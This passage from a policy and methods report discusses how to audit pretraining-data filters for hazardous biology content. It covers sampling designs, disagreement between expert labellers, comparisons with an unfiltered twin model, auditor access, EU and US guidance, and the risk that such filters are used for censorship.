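Even in lawsuits, where relevant documents are more common, the ranges are wide. ACEDS's *There Is No One-Size-Fits-All Sample Size Appropriate for TAR Validation* gives an example in which lawyers sample a discarded set of about 100,000 documents. They can conclude only that the set contains between 60 and 810 relevant documents and that recall is between 83% and 99%.

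A count of misses also reveals little about how important they are. In a patent dispute over a portable fan worn around the neck, one company sampled its null set in 2023 and found two documents it had to hand over. According to the court opinion published by FindLaw, the other side wanted further searches, and the company replied that the proposed search term was unrelated to those two documents. The guidelines for lawyers recommend checking whether each missed document is important and whether it contains anything the others lack. These checks matter even more for a filter, because missing a paper that repeats a textbook does much less harm than missing one that contains the only description of a method.

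### Sampling more heavily at high scores

An auditor can use stratified sampling to look for harmful documents that a classifier narrowly missed. This means dividing the kept documents into groups by score, labeling more from the groups just below the removal threshold, and weighting the results to correct for the uneven sampling.

In the hypothetical example below, a filter has scored and kept 400 million documents, and experts label 3,000 of them.

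| | Highest-scoring 1% | Remaining 99% |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | 4 million | 396 million |
| Labelled | 1,500 | 1,500 |
| Hazardous in the sample | 30 | 0 |
| Estimated misses | 80,000 | 0 |
| Plausible range | 50,000 to 110,000 | 0 to 790,000 |

The experts found a large group of misses and measured it fairly well because half the labels went to the top 1% of documents. A simple random sample of 3,000 would include only about 30 documents from that 1%, and probably none of the hazardous ones. But the other 99% received fewer labels than they would have in a simple random sample, so the upper limit on misses there is looser. If the experts had found a single hazardous document among them, it would have represented 264,000 others.

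Sampling more heavily at high scores does little to find harmful documents that the classifier scored near zero. The estimate of how many harmful documents the filter missed is still right on average over many repeated audits, but in any one audit the sample will probably contain none of these low-scoring documents and the estimate will be too low.

Wei, Zufall and Jia (2023), in *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*, tested how much labelling stratified sampling saves. They built a filter that removed any online comment containing one of ten words, and ran it on about 1.7 million comments that people had already labelled for toxicity. The filter had a recall of 33%, and 4.1% of the comments it kept were toxic. To estimate that 4.1% to within a fifth of its value, an auditor using their best version of stratified sampling would need up to half as many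 labels as with random sampling.

One recommended audit method is to divide the documents into equal-sized groups, label a few from each as a pilot, and use the remaining labels in the groups whose pilot results vary most. Using too many groups wastes labels on the pilot. A poor classifier makes the method less efficient but does not bias the result, because a person makes the final decision on every sampled document.

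Halving the work helps less when misses are very rare. By the standard formula, estimating a share to within a fifth of its true value takes about 2,200 random labels if the share is 4.1% and about 96,000 if it is 0.1%. Halving the larger number would still leave virologists with about 48,000 labels to produce, which is a very large job.

Results from other fields are encouraging but come from easier problems. *An AI-powered Tool for Central Bank Business Liaisons* (2025) describes a test on a classifier that finds paragraphs about wages. The researchers drew 60 paragraphs from each of ten score groups, repeated this 1,000 times, and compared the results with those from random samples. Both methods gave the right recall on average, about 95%, but the reported variance was 0.014 with score groups and 0.034 with random samples.

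An auditor can also use importance sampling, which gives each document its own chance of selection based on its score. *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (Marsigli and Lopez de Haro, 2026) combines this with sampling by group. In a test on images of handwritten digits, where the classifier was wrong about 1% of the time, the combined method with 100 labels was about as precise as random sampling with 900. Gains elsewhere were much smaller. On a set of breast cancer records, importance sampling alone did slightly worse than random sampling because the scores were a poor guide to the errors, but the combined method did modestly better than random sampling.

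The lowest error rate in those tests was 0.44%, several times the rate of misses an auditor would hope to find in a corpus. Scores may also be less useful for rare hazards. *Low-Shot Validation* (2021), a study of classifiers for rare categories, warns that many neural networks give poorly calibrated scores, particularly for rare ones.

### When the experts disagree

These calculations treat the experts' labels as correct. Some will be wrong, and others will depend on where an expert sets the cutoff. In the data that Wei and colleagues used, at least ten people had judged each comment, and a comment counted as toxic if half of them said so. Requiring more of them to agree lowers the share of comments labeled toxic. Requiring more experts to agree on biology labels would similarly change a filter's measured precision and recall, even though the filter's decisions stayed the same.

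Suppose two virologists label the same 400 removed documents, and one calls 70% of them hazardous while the other calls 50% hazardous. The gap is four times the margin of error, and labelling another 4,000 documents would not narrow it. An average of 60% would hide the most useful finding, that the virologists disagree about at least a fifth of the removed documents. A developer could publish both figures and the written definition the virologists used.

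Labelling mistakes distort estimates more in the sample of kept documents. If experts mislabel 5% of the removed documents, the estimate of precision is off by at most 5 points. If they wrongly mark 0.5% of the kept documents as hazardous, a sample of 3,000 will contain about 15 false alarms, which would produce an estimate of 2 million misses even if there were none. A second expert can quickly recheck every apparent miss because there are so few. Hazardous documents that the first expert passed as harmless are harder to find, since the second would have to read the whole sample again.

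Shuffling the removed and kept documents together before review would also help. A virologist who knows that the filter removed a borderline paper may judge it more harshly.

### A second classifier

An independent classifier can help an auditor find misses that the filter's own scores would not reveal. Wei and colleagues tested a filter that was a list of ten words, but they sorted comments into groups using a language model trained on separate labelled examples. The model could give a high score to a toxic comment that contained none of the ten words. Sorting by the number of listed words would have put every miss in the same group as the harmless comments.

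The spam researchers Cormack and Lynam ran several filters and had a person recheck the messages where a filter's result differed from the label. A second classifier would be used similarly on a pretraining corpus, to select documents for experts to review. The experts would make the final decision, because treating the second classifier's output as the truth would replace one classifier's errors with another's.

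A second classifier adds more when its mistakes differ from the first's. If each misses 5% of hazardous documents and their misses are independent, only 0.25% get past both. If both were built from the same collection of papers, as O'Brien and colleagues' blocklist and classifier largely were, they may miss the same documents, and nearly 5% could still get through.

Auditing takes fairly little computation compared with training. O'Brien and colleagues estimate that building and running their full two-stage filter took 0.83% as much computation as training a model. Their classifier read only the 8% of documents that the blocklist had flagged. Running a classifier of the same size over the whole corpus would probably have taken less than 3% of the training computation, and an auditor could use a random subset instead.

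### Comparing the model with an unfiltered twin

Developers can also test a filter by training two otherwise identical models, one on filtered data and one on unfiltered data. The auditor tests both models on the target domain and on the most closely related harmless domain, which for a biology filter is legitimate virology. If the filter works as intended, the model trained on filtered data scores lower than the other on the target domain and the same on the harmless one.

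The scores also reflect things that a document count leaves out, such as hazardous passages in harmless pages, overlap between the missed documents, and the damage that correct removals do to neighbouring subjects.

The comparison doesn't identify which documents caused a difference, and it covers only what the tests measure. An auditor still needs the document samples to decide how to change the filter.

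Test design also matters because models can exploit shortcuts in multiple-choice questions. O'Brien and colleagues had a language model write 1,000 questions from the abstracts of target papers, then tested filtered and unfiltered models on them with and without the abstract. Both kinds of model did well with the abstract, so a gap that appears only without it is probably due to missing knowledge rather than trouble with the questions.

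Small drops in score are easy to overlook. On a test of 400 questions, each model's score has a margin of error of up to 5 points. The margin for the difference between two models is up to 7 points, or somewhat less when both answer the same questions. Two models trained on identical data may also differ by chance, so an auditor would ideally have several models trained on each version of the data.

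Few developers could afford to train even one unfiltered twin at the largest scale. Each of O'Brien and colleagues' models took about 15,600 hours of chip time, or five days on 128 chips. The EU's AI Act sets its strictest duties for general-purpose models starting at 10²⁵ computing operations, about 320 times as many as one of those models used. At the same efficiency, a twin at that threshold would need about 5 million chip-hours, and the leading models are well above it. The twin would also contain the hazardous knowledge the developer was trying to avoid, so the developer would have to guard it closely.

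It takes less compute to filter the pretraining data once and run only the annealing stage twice, with different filtering each time. Annealing was a tenth the length of pretraining in O'Brien and colleagues' models, several of which differ only in how the annealing data was filtered. This comparison measures only the errors made in the annealing data, but that data contains much of the scientific text. A developer could also train pairs of small models, with and without filtering, and extrapolate to larger ones, although filtering affects large models differently from small ones and nobody has tested the trend at the largest sizes.

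### Who could read the removed documents

Publishing the removed documents would let anyone check a filter's precision, but it would also distribute the most hazardous text in the corpus. O'Brien and colleagues withheld the documents they removed, even though their filter targeted fairly harmless proxy knowledge. They released their code and 18 models, including the baseline trained on unfiltered data. They judged this safe because more capable models were already available, an argument that a company with a leading model could not make.

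Outsiders can therefore compare the models freely. The main uncertainty about that filter is how many of the documents it removed were harmless, and the release doesn't resolve this because it has no expert-labelled sample of them.

Independent auditors could read a sample under a confidentiality agreement and publish only the results. The court case about the fan is a partial precedent. According to Sidley, a neutral expert appointed to oversee the dispute worked with both sides on an order requiring the sampling. The company then reviewed its own null set, so its opponent never had to see all the irrelevant documents. A simpler control is to make researchers apply for access, as they must for the collection of target papers behind WMDP-Bio.

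The auditor would need to draw the samples, because a developer that chose them could leave out the hard cases. Similarly, some platforms seem to have tested their moderation systems mostly on posts that someone had already flagged. The auditor would also need virologists with no stake in the company. NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), draft guidance from the US standards agency, notes that such expertise is scarce and that organisations may tightly restrict information about some of these risks. It suggests that government agencies study the most sensitive risks in classified settings.

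Many useful results of such an audit would be safe to publish, including the share removed, the precision with its margin, the upper limit on misses, the rates by subject and language, the agreement between experts, and the scores of any twins. None of these would reveal to an attacker which documents to look for.

### What rules and guidance ask for

No major rules or guidance for AI developers appear to require error rates for a pretraining filter. The most detailed is the safety chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). The Code gives filtering and cleaning training data as one example of a suitable safety measure, according to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025). Companies that sign also recognise the importance of continuously assessing whether their safety measures work. A signatory that filters its training data therefore has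 a reason to measure the filter's errors, but is free to choose how.

Signatories must also submit a report on a model's risks and what they did to reduce them before they release it, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. The EU's AI Office could presumably ask them to include a filter's precision and recall in that report. Enforcement began on 2 August 2026.

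The Code has limited reach. It is voluntary, as CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out, and companies may show compliance with the AI Act by other means. The people who led the drafting of the safety chapter wrote in a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu that they had assumed only about 5 to 15 companies would fall under the chapter's duties. A smaller developer that releases a filtered open-weight model would probably not be one of them.

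In the United States, NIST's guidance is voluntary, and its January 2025 version is still a draft. The first draft, from 2024, listed filtering training data as an example of a safeguard, according to BABL AI's *New NIST Guide Addresses Misuse Risks of Dual-Use AI Models* (2024). In the second draft, NIST acknowledges that few techniques exist for judging whether safeguards are adequate under real-world conditions. That may be true of safeguards in general, but developers can already measure a filter's precision with little effort. The International AI Safety Report 2026 is a review of evidence by scientists, so it imposes no duties.

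Online platforms, by contrast, must report error rates under the EU's Digital Services Act. Wei and colleagues warned in 2023 that the Act's request for "indicators of the accuracy" of automated moderation was too vague, because a platform could choose whichever test data and measure made it look best. Their word filter, for example, was nearly 95% accurate but missed two thirds of the toxic comments.

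They argued that regulators should read "accuracy" as precision and recall, partly on legal grounds. Precision reflects how well a platform respects freedom of expression, because each wrongful removal interferes with someone's right to it. Recall reflects how well the platform protects people from discrimination, because each miss leaves illegal or discriminatory content in place. A single combined score would hide which right the platform had favoured. The legal argument does not carry over directly to training data, because leaving a web page out of a corpus does not silence its author, but a combined score would still hide the balance between wrongful removals and misses.

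### Filters as tools for censorship

Sarah Ball and Phil Hackemann argue in *Position* (August 2026) that a method that removes knowledge of biology from a model could also remove knowledge of a massacre or an opposition movement. The paper covers pretraining filters, safety training and the screening of replies. They count a use of these methods as misuse if it violates internationally recognised human rights, or if it serves a few powerful actors at the expense of users who cannot see or challenge the decision.

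Of the methods Ball and Hackemann compare, filtering pretraining data is the hardest to abuse, because it requires access to the whole training process and a great deal of computing power. It is also the most thorough, because a model cannot recount an event that was absent from its training data unless someone supplies the information later. They say keyword lists are good at removing specific facts or historical events, while classifiers can remove broader ideas and viewpoints.

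The paper's main example is China. It cites a 2024 Financial Times report that Chinese AI companies filter out "problematic" information and build lists of keywords that violate "core socialist values". According to the paper, Western models also censor their answers to some extent when users write in Simplified Chinese, which it attributes to the Chinese state's influence over the text available for training.

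Ball and Hackemann reject the objection that the danger is overstated because a government can simply ban a foreign model and courts in democracies protect free speech. They reply that many countries lack such laws, and that the US constitution might protect a private company that slants its own model. They also reject the opposite objection, that research on these methods should stop, because unprotected models can do serious harm. They ask instead for more outside scrutiny, better tests for suppressed information, and a market with several competing models.

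An audit that reported only error rates would not reveal censorship. If a developer defines criticism of the government as hazardous, removing it counts as correct, and the filter could have 100% precision. The auditor would need to see the definition and the blocklist, and judge the removed documents by an independent standard.

Reading a random sample of removed documents would catch broad censorship. If political text made up at least 0.75% of what a filter removed, a sample of 400 would contain at least one example 95% of the time. But a sample could easily miss narrower censorship. If a filter removed 3.9 million documents, and 1,000 of them were about one protest, a sample of 400 would have only about a 10% chance of including any of those. To find censorship this narrow, an auditor would have to pick sensitive subjects in advance and check what share of the documents on each one the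 filter kept.

These audits don't work if the developer refuses access or the state that wants the censorship also controls the auditor. For those cases, *Position* proposes standard tests of suppressed information that anyone could run on a finished model without the developer's help. Existing tests mostly cover Chinese censorship or historical figures, and Ball and Hackemann want versions that cover more countries and kinds of information. Such a test could show that a model lacks information about an event that rival models describe in detail, but not whether the developer filtered it out or the corpus contained little about the event because someone else had already removed it from the web.
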